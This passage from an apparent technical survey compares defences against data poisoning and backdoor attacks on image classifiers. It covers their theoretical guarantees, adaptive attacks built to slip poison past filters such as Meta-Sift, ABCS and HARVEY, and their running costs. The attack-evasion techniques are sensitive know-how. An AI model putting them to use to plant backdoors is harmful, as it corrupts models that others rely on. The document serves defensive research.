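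Suppose 1,000 images fall into clean groups of 400, 300 and 100 and a poisoned group of 200. The clean groups vote for one another and against the poisoned group, so each clean group gets at least 800 votes and the poisoned group gets at most 200, however it votes. If 600 of the 1,000 images were poisoned, the poisoned groups could vote for one another, and the method could identify them as clean and the clean groups as poisoned. This is the traffic-sign problem again, and the theorem avoids it by assuming a clean majority.

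Together, the two theorems guarantee perfect purity and perfect retention, but the procedure they describe is impossible to run in practice. Finding the best set means comparing all the subsets of the data, and a dataset of 50,000 images has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Jin and colleagues instead use an approximation that trains on a random quarter of a subset, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, and gradually shrinks the subset. They prove that a simplified version of this converges to a local optimum, but not that the resulting groups are pure. Their practical vote also differs from the one in Theorem 3.4. It judges images one at a time, and any image whose loss is in the lower half of its class is kept regardless of the result.

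The compatibility property is also a strong assumption. If an attacker makes faint changes to pictures of dogs and leaves the labels correct, a model trained on clean pictures of dogs will probably classify most of them correctly and vote for them. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack distorts its images enough to make them hard to classify, which may be why the practical method stopped it in 41 of 45 tests.

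The method cut the attack success rate below 1% in 134 of the 165 tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. In one success, it kept only 23 of 250 airplane pictures that the attacker had relabelled as birds and discarded about 3,800 clean images, for a normalised corruption ratio of about 10%. In the worst failure among the same group of tests, it kept 981 of 1,000 bird pictures relabelled as dogs, and the attack still succeeded 74% of the time. Because the method also discarded about 3,600 clean images, the ratio was about 106%, slightly worse than chance.

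### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a defender has to assume something, they should assume something that a successful backdoor makes likely. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as having cat ears or a yellow square. To measure its strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the average margin on images with the feature when the training subset contains *k* other images with it. The margin is the model's score for the image's label minus its highest score for any other class. The feature's strength is

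*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

which is how much one more example helps. A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of *k*, because models do badly on triggered images when *k* is zero and well when all the poisoned images are present.

The theorem assumes that the trigger is stronger, by some amount δ, than every other feature shared by the same number of images. It also assumes that a model's margin on an image can be predicted by adding up one weight for each image in the training subset. Each weight depends only on the training image and the image being predicted.

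With these weights, the defender can detect poison by searching for a group of images with high weights for one another. To score a group, the defender takes each image in it, averages the weights that the other images in the group have for that image, and subtracts the average weight of the images outside. Suppose two poisoned images each have a weight of 2.0 for the other, two clean dog images each have a weight of 0.5 for the other, and all other weights are zero.

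| Group of two | Score of first image | Score of second image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both poisoned images | 1.0 − 0 | 1.0 − 0 | 2.0 |
| Both dogs | 0.25 − 0 | 0.25 − 0 | 0.5 |
| One poisoned image and one dog | 0 − 1.0 | 0 − 0.25 | −1.25 |

According to the theorem, the group with the highest total is exactly the set of poisoned images if δ is large enough compared with the error in the predicted margins. All the other images are clean, so purity and retention are both perfect.

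That condition is hard to meet because a feature can be any property, including membership in a group made by swapping one poisoned image for a clean one. With 750 poisoned images, this feature is almost as strong as the trigger, so δ has to be tiny and the predictions extremely accurate. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one would want to allow only "valid" features, which could make the trigger's lead larger, but they don't define which features are valid.

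The search also requires knowing the number of poisoned images, and it is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Khaddaj and colleagues don't assume the number is known and try several group sizes. For each size, they start from 1,000 random groups and keep swapping images in and out while the total improves. Images that often end up in the final groups get high scores. Estimating the weights required training 100,000 models per experiment.

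They ran eight experiments on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned. To check the first assumption, they used the true list of poisoned images to compute how strongly the poison affected each image. They then measured how often a random poisoned image ranked above a random clean one. The next column gives the same measure for the scores from the practical search, which doesn't use the list. The last two columns show how many triggered images the model classified correctly before and after they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in the second experiment).

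| Experiment | Ranking with poison known | Ranking from search | Triggered images correct, no defence | Triggered images correct, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dirty-label | 99.9% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 85.1% |
| 2, dirty-label | 60.9% | 92.3% (smaller subsets) | 12.9% | 83.1% |
| 3, dirty-label | 98.0% | 74.4% | 49.6% | 84.1% |
| 4, dirty-label | 97.7% | 80.2% | 10.7% | 83.7% |
| 5, clean-label | 99.9% | 93.4% | 75.6% | 83.7% |
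| 6, clean-label | 99.9% | 93.2% | 41.9% | 84.8% |
| 7, clean-label, undistorted | 97.0% | 91.1% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| 8, clean-label, undistorted | 98.3% | 95.5% | 52.1% | 84.7% |

The assumption failed in the second experiment. Each model had trained on a random half of the data, which already contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference. The trigger's strength was therefore close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead, the figure rose from 60.9% to 99.3%. A defender couldn't have found the problem with this check, because it requires the list of poisoned images.

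The check is also indirect. A high figure means that poisoned images respond to other poisoned images more than clean images do, but another group of images could still respond to one another even more strongly.

The method worked as a defence in all eight experiments and lowered clean accuracy by about two to three percentage points. But it recovered clean data much less well than the theorem describes, since a ranking of 74.4% is far from exact separation. The method would also damage a clean dataset, because some natural feature is always the strongest. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature.

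### A purity guarantee from a small clean set

Outside information can replace assumptions about the attack. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trusted set to weight the training examples, as MW-Net does. It proves that, in a toy linear model, the examples selected this way are all clean with high probability, even when about half the data is corrupted.

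In the traffic-sign example, selection became hopeless at one half. One trusted picture of the sign would have settled that case, and the trusted set has the same role here. The proof doesn't cover the large language models in the experiments, and a defender who is sifting data to obtain a trusted set doesn't have one to start with.

### Bounding the damage instead of finding the poison

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study how much harm an attacker can do when the defender filters the training data. The attacker sees all the clean data, knows the defence and adds poisoned examples equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean ones. The filter accepts only points in a fixed region, for example those close enough to the true average of their class. The defender then trains a linear classifier on the accepted points.

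They bound the final model's average loss on clean data by

(average clean loss of θ) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any point the filter accepts),

where θ is any model the defender cares to try. The proof relies on how the final model is trained. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total can't be higher than that of θ. Against a fixed θ, the attacker can do no worse damage than to put all the poison at the accepted point where θ has its highest loss. If θ has an average clean loss of 0.03, its highest loss on an accepted point is 0.2 and ε is 0.3, the bound is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09.

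Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest bound by alternating between finding the worst accepted point and improving θ on it. The points they find also make a good attack, so they can check how tight the bound is. The result relies on the approximations that the loss on training data is close to the loss on new data and that the clean points the filter removes don't matter much. It also needs a convex loss, which rules out neural networks.

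With ε at 0.3, so that 23% of the combined dataset was poisoned, the certified upper bound on error was 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks tested pushed the error above 4%. The same kind of filter did much worse on film reviews, where adding poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews have tens of thousands of possible words, most of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to construct harmful points that the filter still accepts.

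All these filters used the true class averages, which a real defender doesn't know. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the averages from the poisoned data, an attacker with ε = 0.3 could shift them and raise the error on the dataset of ones and sevens from 1% to 40%. That dataset was still safe when ε was 0.05 or less. Computing the bound also requires the clean data, so they recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage, not to certify a model in use.

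A low bound also doesn't guarantee that the filtered data is free of poison. The worst attack puts all its points inside the accepted region, so the filter removes none of them. If the filter also discards 30% of the clean data, the poison share rises from 23% to 30%, a normalised corruption ratio of 130%. The bound doesn't cover backdoors either, because it limits the average loss on ordinary inputs, and a backdoored model does well on those.

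### Filtering until the moments look right

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, has a more flexible kind of filter. The defender knows roughly what the moments of the clean data, such as the mean and variance, should be. If the variance in some direction is too high, they delete the most extreme points in that direction and check again. They stop when the variance is not too high in any direction.

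Suppose clean values should have a variance of about 1, and a dataset has four values at −1, four at 1 and two poisoned ones at 10. The variance is 16.8, so the filter deletes the two values at 10. The variance falls to 1, and the filter stops. If the attacker had put the poisoned values at 1 instead, the variance would be 0.96 and the filter would keep both, but they would move the mean only from 0 to 0.2. The guarantee is that any poison left in the data can't move the estimate far, so it doesn't matter which points are poisoned.

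Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, extend this idea to classification. The attacker replaces a fraction η of the examples with anything at all, including wrong labels. The defender also has a reference sample of clean inputs without labels. The filter repeats four steps:

1. Consider all polynomials up to a chosen degree that are small on average over the reference sample.
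2. Find the one with the largest total over the current data.
3. If that total is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, find a cut-off that the data exceeds much more often than the reference sample does, and delete the points beyond it.

They prove that the number of clean examples the filter deletes is at most

(total deleted)/*R* + ε*m*/2,

where *m* is the size of the original clean dataset, ε is the error the defender will accept and *R* controls how cautious the filter is. With *m* = 50,000, *R* = 10 and ε = 0.01, a filter that deletes 2,000 points deletes at most 200 + 250 = 450 clean ones, less than 1%. This is a retention guarantee. Klivans and colleagues state that the filtered data can still contain many outliers, so there is no matching guarantee of purity.

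They instead guarantee that a classifier trained on the filtered data has an error of at most 2η + ε. The factor of 2 is easiest to see without a filter. If an attacker replaces 5 of 100 examples, the true rule makes at most five mistakes on the new data, and so does the rule that best fits the new data. But the best-fitting rule's five mistakes might all be on the remaining clean examples, and it might also misclassify the five examples that the attacker removed, for a total of ten mistakes on the original 100.

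*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the error to η + ε, the best possible. It builds on a method by Blanc that had this guarantee but was too slow to use. The classifier has to give partly random answers. To see why this helps, suppose two rules fit the data equally well, each on the assumption that the attacker replaced 5% of it. The rules can disagree on at most 10% of inputs. A defender who picks the wrong rule is wrong on all of those inputs, while one who tosses a coin for each is wrong on half of them, or at most 5% of all inputs, whichever rule is true. The coin-tossing defender therefore gets the best possible error without identifying the poisoned examples.

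The 2025 paper also covers datasets that are mostly poison, as long as the attacker only adds examples. If the whole dataset is *Q* times as large as its clean part, the learned rule's error on clean data is at most *Q* times the best rule's error on the whole dataset, plus ε. For example, if there are 1,000 clean examples and 2,000 added ones, and the best rule makes 100 mistakes on all 3,000, the bound is 3 × 3.3%, or 10%, plus ε. This is the same as counting all 100 mistakes against the clean examples. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee less than half of this bound in general, because the clean examples aren't marked as clean. If the attacker adds a copy of each clean example with the opposite label, the best rule is wrong on half of the data, so the bound is at least 2 × 50% = 100% and guarantees nothing.

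These results require stronger assumptions and far more data than a defender of image data has. The clean inputs must follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve, and the size of the reference sample required by the 2025 proof grows very quickly with the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, and polynomials of degree 2, the required size includes a factor of 3,072⁴, or about 90 trillion.

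Other researchers have found faster methods for linear classifiers. The algorithm in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) deletes points far from the origin, then gives each remaining point a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted variance stays within a limit. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) adapts this to problems where only a few input values matter. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) uses outlier removal as one step for inputs whose values are all −1 or 1. Weighting limits the influence of bad points, which is enough for these methods, but it doesn't clearly separate clean examples from poisoned ones.

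### Voting over separate parts of the data

Certified voting needs no assumption about what the poison looks like, and it works with neural networks. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example the attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose a defender splits 50,000 images into 250 parts of 200 and trains one model on each part. For a new picture, 140 models vote "stop", 90 vote "speed limit" and 20 vote for other signs. "Stop" leads by 50 votes, and each model that switches from "stop" to "speed limit" cuts the lead by two. After 24 switches, "stop" still wins by 116 to 114, and the 25th produces a tie. Therefore, no set of 24 added images could have changed this answer, whatever they contain. The same reasoning holds for a picture with a trigger on it.

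The guarantee applies to each answer separately, and the method removes no poison from the data. It also lowers accuracy, because each model in this example learns from only 200 images. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such methods, including one by Levine and Feizi, do well only if features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy. Most of the 250 models might never see a hairless dog, for example. The best result that Jin and colleagues cite, from 2022, certified only 16% of CIFAR-10 against 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the training set.

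### Which practical methods have no purity guarantee

Meta-Sift has no guarantee of recovering clean data. No one has proved that the best split is clean, and the algorithm stops long before it reaches that split. Its perfect selections in Zeng and colleagues' tests don't prove that it would work against a new attack.

Among the filters, spectral signatures comes closest to a guarantee of recovering clean data, but a defender can't check the condition in Tran and colleagues' theorem without knowing which images are poisoned. The guarantees for SPECTRE's robust estimator don't cover which images the filter keeps. The theorems for the ideal versions of Jin and colleagues' and Khaddaj and colleagues' methods don't carry over to the practical versions.

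For the other methods described so far, the evidence of purity comes only from experiments. These methods include Deep k-NN, EPIC, ABL, HARVEY, ABCS, MSPC, FLARE, Telltale, Topological Invariance Sifting, CLIP-guided separation, confusion training, SCR and SAGE. A defender who is training a neural network on images and needs a proven limit on the effect of poison can use certified voting, but it doesn't produce a clean base set.

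## How the methods hold up against attackers who know them

Most of the attacks described so far weren't designed to get past the defence in question, which often didn't exist yet. An attacker who has read about a filter can look for poison that it won't remove. Defenders publish their methods, so a defence has to withstand these adaptive attacks.

### Poison designed to pass anomaly detectors

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tried old and new attacks on the same five filters. The filters score examples by distance to the class average, distance along the line between the two class averages, training loss, distance from the data's main directions of variation, or distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. Each filter deletes a fixed share of every class.

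None of the older attacks tested got past these filters, but three new attacks designed to evade filters did. Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a spam classifier trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier for IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%.

The nearest-neighbour filter failed because a few poisoned points placed close together make one another look normal. The distance to the class average is harder to manipulate, since 3% poison can barely move the average, but the attacker can search for harmful points close enough to the average to pass. Both filters depend on each harmful example looking unusual on its own. Koh and colleagues point out that this suits independent errors, but an attacker can coordinate all the poisoned points.

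They also found that two obvious remedies can fail. Deleting points with a high loss doesn't help if the attacker chooses points that the poisoned model fits well. Stronger regularisation, which limits how much any single example can affect the model, can make the attack more damaging because the model is then less able to fit the poisoned points as exceptions.

These tests show that a filter can stop all the older attacks it is tested against and still have a serious weakness. They don't show how often a filter for neural networks would fail, because the models were linear and the attacks raised the overall error instead of planting a backdoor. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers know.

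### When poisoned images don't stand apart in feature space

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering all depend on poisoned and clean images having different features. The Adaptive Blend and Adaptive Patch attacks target that difference. Hou and colleagues explain that Adaptive Patch uses correctly labelled images that carry the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that the spectral filter and SPECTRE performed poorly against these attacks, which they attribute to the way the poisoned images scatter in feature space.

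Poisoned and clean images can also fail to separate when nobody has tried to hide the poison. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with a fixed encoder, SPECTRE found 22% of the BadNets images and 29% of the Blend images but flagged about 38% of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging images at random. Activation clustering found 72% of the BadNets images and none of the Blend images.

This is likely because an encoder never trained on a trigger doesn't necessarily give triggered images similar features. The separation seen in ordinary training seems to arise largely because the model learns the backdoor, so it depends on both the defender's training method and the attack.

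### What the newer defences tested

The designers of each defence ran the tests below themselves. Such a test is most informative when the attacker knows the method, the disguised poison still works on an undefended model, and the attacker accounts for the defender training new models on the disguised data.

| Defence | Was the attack built for this defence? | Did it work without a defence? | Did it allow for retraining? |
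|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | Yes | In three of six cases | No |
| Topological Invariance Sifting | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the encoder barely changes |
| FLARE | No, an existing attack | Not reported | No |
| HARVEY | Yes, but only a simple decoy | Not reported | No |
| ABCS | Yes | Yes, though often less well | In one of five tests |

Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift against an attacker who had the whole dataset and full knowledge of the method. The attacker added faint noise to already poisoned images to make them look clean either to a model trained on clean data or to a set of trained sifters. The noise worked against the models it was fitted to. With the clean-data model, the average loss on the poisoned images fell from 5.1 to 0.0015. With the sifters, the original set would have picked only poisoned images from the attacked class.

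But a defender trains new sifters on the data they receive. The new sifters selected 1,000 clean images in both tests for each of three attacks.

Half of these six results mean little, because the disguise had also broken the attack. The success rate of Narcissus fell from 100% to 6% in one test and 10% in the other, and that of targeted label changes fell from 28% to 6% in the first test. The other three results are more impressive because the attacks still worked, with BadNets succeeding about 90% of the time in both tests and the label changes 46% of the time in the second.

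Even there, the attacker had fitted the noise to models the defender wouldn't use. A stronger attacker would retrain the sifters after each change and adjust the noise again. Zeng and colleagues argue that this is difficult because Meta-Sift consists of two nested optimisation problems, and they leave open whether a successful attack exists. But difficulty alone isn't much protection, because Koh and colleagues also faced a nested problem they couldn't solve exactly and found approximations that were good enough, although only for linear models.

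**Topological Invariance Sifting.** On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues test an attacker who knows the sifting method and has the encoder and the dataset. The attacker designs a trigger that imitates clean images of the target class in the layers that the method compares. The paper also uses "adaptive" for four other attacks, which poison the encoder and the dataset with the same trigger, but these aren't adaptive in the usual sense because the attackers don't know what defence they face. The table shows the results of the CIFAR-10 test as the attacker changed the pixels more, on a scale of 0 to 255. T-Core is the full defence built on the sifted images.

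| Largest change to a pixel | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, T-Core | Poisoned images selected as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.7% | 5.7% | 0 |
| 8 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 1 |
| 12 | 96.5% | 21.5% | 4 |
| 16 | 96.8% | 92.5% | 38 |

If the attacker poisoned 20% of the class, the paper's default, the method would have selected 50 to 62 images from that class. A random selection of that size would include 10 to 12 poisoned images on average, so at the largest change the method selected three to four times as many poisoned images as chance would.

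A limit of 16 is ordinary in this field, though Zhang and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the attacker needed such a large change. The standard version of Narcissus uses the same limit, as does Zhao and Wressnegger's clean-label attack. Professional annotators also missed most of the poisoned images in attacks of this type.

This is the most informative of the adaptive tests because it continued until the defence failed, which gives a defender some idea of the defence's limits.

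Hou and colleagues tested FLARE on Adaptive Patch with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. It found 92.1% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.05% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged images leaves about 395 poisoned ones, or 0.9% of the remaining data. They don't report whether a model trained on that data had a backdoor, but some other attacks need far fewer poisoned images to plant one.

Adaptive Patch also predates FLARE and was designed to defeat filters that look at features in a single layer. A test aimed at FLARE would challenge FLARE's assumption that poisoned images form the more stable of two clusters.

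Hou and colleagues also tested five attacks at poison rates as low as 2%, and FLARE still found nearly all the poison. Low poison rates therefore probably don't fully explain why FLARE did so much worse in the tests by SCR's developers. Those tests used existing attacks, so a method's results can vary widely between research teams even when no attacker has adapted to it.

Telltale also did well against Adaptive Blend, an attack designed for other filters. But Adaptive Blend blurs differences in features, while Telltale follows an example's loss over time. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Telltale would do against an attacker who tries to imitate the loss pattern of clean examples.

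Zhao and Wressnegger tested **HARVEY** against a decoy. The attacker fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean picture, hoping HARVEY will learn to recognise the copies instead of the backdoor. In 12 tests on CIFAR-10, the backdoor never worked more than 2.6% of the time, and at most 0.5% of the data HARVEY kept was poisoned.

The decoy did lower clean accuracy, to between 88.1% and 92.3%, compared with 93.1% to 94.0% in HARVEY's ordinary tests. This was partly because the copies replaced useful images and partly because HARVEY discarded more clean data. An attacker who only wanted to make the model worse would have had some success.

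The decoy test also did not reveal a much bigger weakness, which was to Adaptive Blend, an attack that had been public since 2023, two years before the HARVEY paper. Adaptive Blend later defeated HARVEY in Zhao and Wressnegger's own tests.

Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS) keeps images that the model is unsure about, so an attacker might choose to poison those. When Zhao and Wressnegger tried this with seven attacks, the attacks succeeded 1.3% to 11.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% to 5.7% when they didn't target those images.

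They also tried a more thorough search that retrains the model up to ten times and keeps only the poisoned images on which its confidence stays lowest. WaNet's success rate was 2.4% after ten rounds, compared with 6.4% for the simple version. The more thorough search should have helped the attacker, so it probably didn't work well, and the low figure isn't strong evidence for ABCS.

Two further tests, one that took all the poisoned images from a single class and one that mixed four triggers, had little effect on ABCS. In another test, the attacker released only the half of CIFAR-10 that ABCS would have chosen anyway, with poison added, which left few easy clean images to discard. Under WaNet, 1.4% of the images that ABCS kept were poisoned. The attack then succeeded only 4.4% of the time, but 100 images drawn at random from that subset would all be clean only about one time in four.

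These tests vary which images, labels or triggers the attacker uses, but the attacker never optimises the changes to the images against ABCS's score. Zhang and colleagues did run that kind of test against their own method.

### Tests by other researchers

The outside tests described so far used existing attacks, often in new conditions, but such tests can still expose weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues ran Meta-Sift with a fixed encoder on CIFAR-10 and poisoned 30% of one class with SIG, an old clean-label attack. Of the 50 images Meta-Sift selected from that class, 48 were poisoned. Meta-Sift had passed both of its developers' white-box tests, yet it failed against an attacker who knew nothing about it.

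### Whether disguise weakens an attack

Disguising poison doesn't always make it less effective, though defenders often argue that it should, because poison works by differing from clean data. Narcissus nearly stopped working once Zeng and colleagues had disguised it. But larger pixel changes made the trigger aimed at Topological Invariance Sifting both harder to detect and more effective, and the only drawback for the attacker was that the changes became more visible.

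Zhao and Wressnegger measured the trade-off for ABCS by giving some poisoned images random labels, which keeps the model's predictions for them uncertain for longer. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ABCS, no random labels | No defence, 10% random | ABCS, 10% random | No defence, 50% random | ABCS, 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.0% | 99.3% | 3.4% | 73.2% | 16.6% |
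| Blend | 0.8% | 95.0% | 2.4% | 64.7% | 9.7% |
| IAB | 1.2% | 98.8% | 5.7% | 71.3% | 30.0% |
| WaNet | 0.9% | 90.5% | 3.3% | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| ISSBA | 1.2% | 94.1% | 1.4% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Low Frequency | 3.0% | 97.0% | 8.9% | 71.4% | 24.0% |
| Adaptive Blend | 5.7% | 65.6% | 13.9% | 33.1% | 15.7% |

There is a trade-off, because with half of the labels random, every attack did much worse even on an undefended model, where each had previously succeeded at least 95% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger emphasise the results with 10% random labels, where ABCS still kept the success rates of six of the seven attacks below 9%.

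The disguise made all seven attacks more successful against ABCS, which is what matters to an attacker who expects that defence. IAB's success rate fell by more than a quarter on undefended models but rose about 25-fold against ABCS. For six of the attacks, the success rate against ABCS was still rising at 50%, the highest share tested, so the worst-case rate may be higher than 30%.

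## How long the methods take and how much clean data they keep

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift took about eight minutes to select a base set, while ranking the same images by self-influence took seven hours. The comparison is fair because both methods were timed on the same type of graphics card with similar networks. Times from different papers are rarely this comparable, so it also helps to count each method's passes through the data.

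### Counting passes through the data

A training pass goes through the whole dataset once and updates the model. A scoring pass only computes each image's loss or features. It takes about a third as long, because training also works backwards through the network, which takes roughly twice as long as the forward calculation. If one ordinary training epoch is the unit, a method's cost is approximately

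*M*(*E* + *S*/3) + *X*,

where *M* is the number of models, *E* and *S* are the training and scoring passes for each model, and *X* is everything else, such as clustering.

Zeng and colleagues measured training times that can be used to check this formula. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 5,411 seconds for 200 epochs on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, or about 27 seconds per epoch.

| Method | Models | Training passes each | Scoring passes each | Estimated cost (epochs) | Measured cost (epochs) |
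|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Meta-Sift | 5 | 4 | 1 | 21.7 | 18.5 |
| Spectral score | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200.3 | 200.5 |

Meta-Sift trains each sifter in two passes through the data. The second pass takes about three times the usual work because a trial step and a meta-update come before each real step. Including the warm-up, the total work equals about four ordinary passes. The measured time is a little lower than this estimate, perhaps because Meta-Sift skips some layers when it adjusts the weights.

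The formula doesn't help with self-influence, where *X* dominates. Computing the scores after training took another 19,832 seconds, about 0.4 seconds per image, which is as long as 733 epochs of training.

### When to count the cost of training the model

Spectral scoring takes 15 seconds on a trained model, but training that model takes an hour and a half. The table gives Zeng and colleagues' times in seconds, including model training where a method needs it.

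| Dataset | Ordinary training | Class-mean distance | Early loss | Spectral score | Self-influence | Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,411 | 10 | 210 | 5,426 | 25,243 | 500 |
| GTSRB | 480 | 10 | 110 | 495 | 17,912 | 400 |
| PubFig | 2,100 | 10 | 140 | 2,115 | 23,145 | 400 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 7,200 | 10 | 240 | 7,215 | Not run | 600 |

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift was 50 times faster than self-influence and 11 times faster than spectral scoring. Class-mean distance and early loss were both faster than Meta-Sift on every dataset, although Zeng and colleagues describe Meta-Sift as orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. Its lead over spectral scoring was smaller on GTSRB, where ordinary training lasted only 50 epochs. Meta-Sift took 400 seconds there, and spectral scoring took 495.

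Whether to include the training time depends on what the defender does next. If they plan to train a model on the poisoned data anyway and then repair it with I-BAU or Neural Cleanse, they need that model whichever sifter they choose, so spectral scoring adds 15 seconds and Meta-Sift adds 500. If they instead plan to delete the poison and train a new model from scratch, they train the first model only for the filter, so its 5,411 seconds count toward the filtering time. A defender who trains ten models on the same cleaned data can spread that time over all ten.

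In the repair case, Meta-Sift is 33 times slower than spectral scoring, but it adds only 9% to the total training time and produces a much purer base set.

### HARVEY and ABCS

HARVEY and ABCS both end by training a model, so their published times include work that the defender would have to do anyway. Zhao and Wressnegger report HARVEY's time by stage on CIFAR-10 with an RTX 3090: 0.10 hours for the first split, 0.43 for learning the backdoor, 0.01 for the second split and 0.42 for the final training. The total was 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. The filtering takes about as long as one ordinary training run, and the final training is slightly shorter than usual because it uses fewer images.

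HARVEY learns the backdoor in 20 rounds of ten epochs each. Because the rounds use only part of the data, they took only about as long as 82 ordinary epochs, assuming the ordinary run lasted 100 epochs like HARVEY's final training. The paper describes HARVEY as slightly faster than ABL and CBD (which trains a backdoored model and then a second model that differs from it as much as possible). But by the published times, both were faster than HARVEY, at 0.56 hours for ABL and 0.60 for CBD.

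Zhao and Wressnegger report ABCS's total time as a multiple of ordinary training time: 0.97 on CIFAR-10, 0.75 on GTSRB and 1.25 on Tiny-ImageNet. Under the Blend attack, ABCS kept 54%, 33% and 82% of these datasets, respectively. If the final training time is proportional to the number of images kept, selecting them took 0.42 to 0.43 of an ordinary run on each dataset. The total is then about 0.43 plus the share kept, so ABCS saves time when it keeps less than about 57% of the data.

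A method's running time as a multiple of ordinary training depends on how long the ordinary training took. Both papers used an RTX 3090 and the same type of network on CIFAR-10, yet ordinary training took 0.52 hours in the HARVEY paper and 1.47 in the ABCS paper. DBD, which spends 1,000 epochs learning features without labels, took about the same time in both, 19 hours and 18, but that was 37 times ordinary training in the HARVEY paper and 12 times in the ABCS paper.

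ABCS also looks faster because its time is compared with a longer ordinary training run. If its selection phase took the same number of hours but ordinary training took only 0.52 hours, ABCS would take about 1.75 times as long as ordinary training, close to HARVEY's 1.83.

### Estimates for the other methods

The pass count gives a rough idea of what several other methods cost on top of a 200-epoch training run:

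- **FLARE** needs one fully trained model, one scoring pass and some clustering. Hou and colleagues compress the descriptions of the images first to make the clustering faster.
- **Telltale** also needs a fully trained model, plus every image's loss after each epoch. Computing these losses separately would take up to 200 scoring passes, or 67 epochs. Reusing the losses that training produces anyway would cost almost nothing, but they would be less consistent because the model changes during each epoch.
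- **MSPC** scores every image and its 11 brighter copies in each round, which takes about four epochs per round before any work on the mask.
- **CLIP-guided separation** needs only five epochs of training and one scoring pass to split the data, plus one pass through CLIP, which may be a much larger network.
- **Topological Invariance Sifting** trains just a few layers on top of a fixed encoder, so each of its training passes is cheap.

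Khaddaj and colleagues' method, which is based on the strongest feature, is much slower than the others. They trained 100,000 models per experiment, each on at most half of the data. Even at one minute per model, that would take 69 days on a single graphics card. At the speed of Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training, it would take more than eight years. The method is useful for testing a theory but too slow for most defenders.

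### Memory

Memory can limit Meta-Sift before running time does, because the method keeps five altered copies of the dataset. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the five copies take about 3 GB for CIFAR-10 and 39 GB for a ten-class ImageNet subset, and would take 3.9 TB for all of ImageNet.

Most of this seems avoidable with two changes that should not affect the result. A defender could alter each batch of images just before scoring it and then discard the altered versions, keeping only a running total of each image's weights. They could also train the sifters one after another and delete each one after use.

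Sifting all of ImageNet in 100 groups of ten classes would take about 17 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti if each group takes 600 seconds. The groups are independent, so ten cards could finish in under two hours.

FLARE's memory use grows with the number of feature maps in the network. A ResNet-18 has between 4,000 and 5,000, so FLARE's descriptions of 50,000 images take up to 1 GB before compression. Telltale's losses from 200 epochs would take only 40 MB, and ABCS needs a single running total for each image.

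### Q-Detection and the projected quantum speed-up

*Q-Detection* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses quantum computers to try to speed up this kind of sifting. It has the same nested objective as Meta-Sift but trains the weight network differently. It treats the network as a set of linked variables, each either +1 or −1, and uses a quantum device to search for the combination of values with the lowest energy.

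The device does this twice, once freely and once with the output nudged towards the desired answer. For two linked switches *s*₁ and *s*₂, the strength of the link then changes in proportion to

−[(*s*₁*s*₂ when nudged) − (*s*₁*s*₂ when free)].

Suppose the switches disagree in the free search, so their product is −1, and agree in the nudged search, so their product is +1. The link then changes by an amount proportional to −2. In this system, a lower link value reduces the energy of agreement, so the switches are more likely to agree next time without a nudge.

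He et al. tested Q-Detection on GTSRB in 16 settings, covering three attacks at various poison rates, and selected 4,000 images each time. They simulated the quantum devices on ordinary computers. With 5,000 simulated qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), Q-Detection selected no poisoned images in any setting, and Meta-Sift also selected none. With 500 qubits, Q-Detection did worse than chance in three settings, and with 20 it failed completely.

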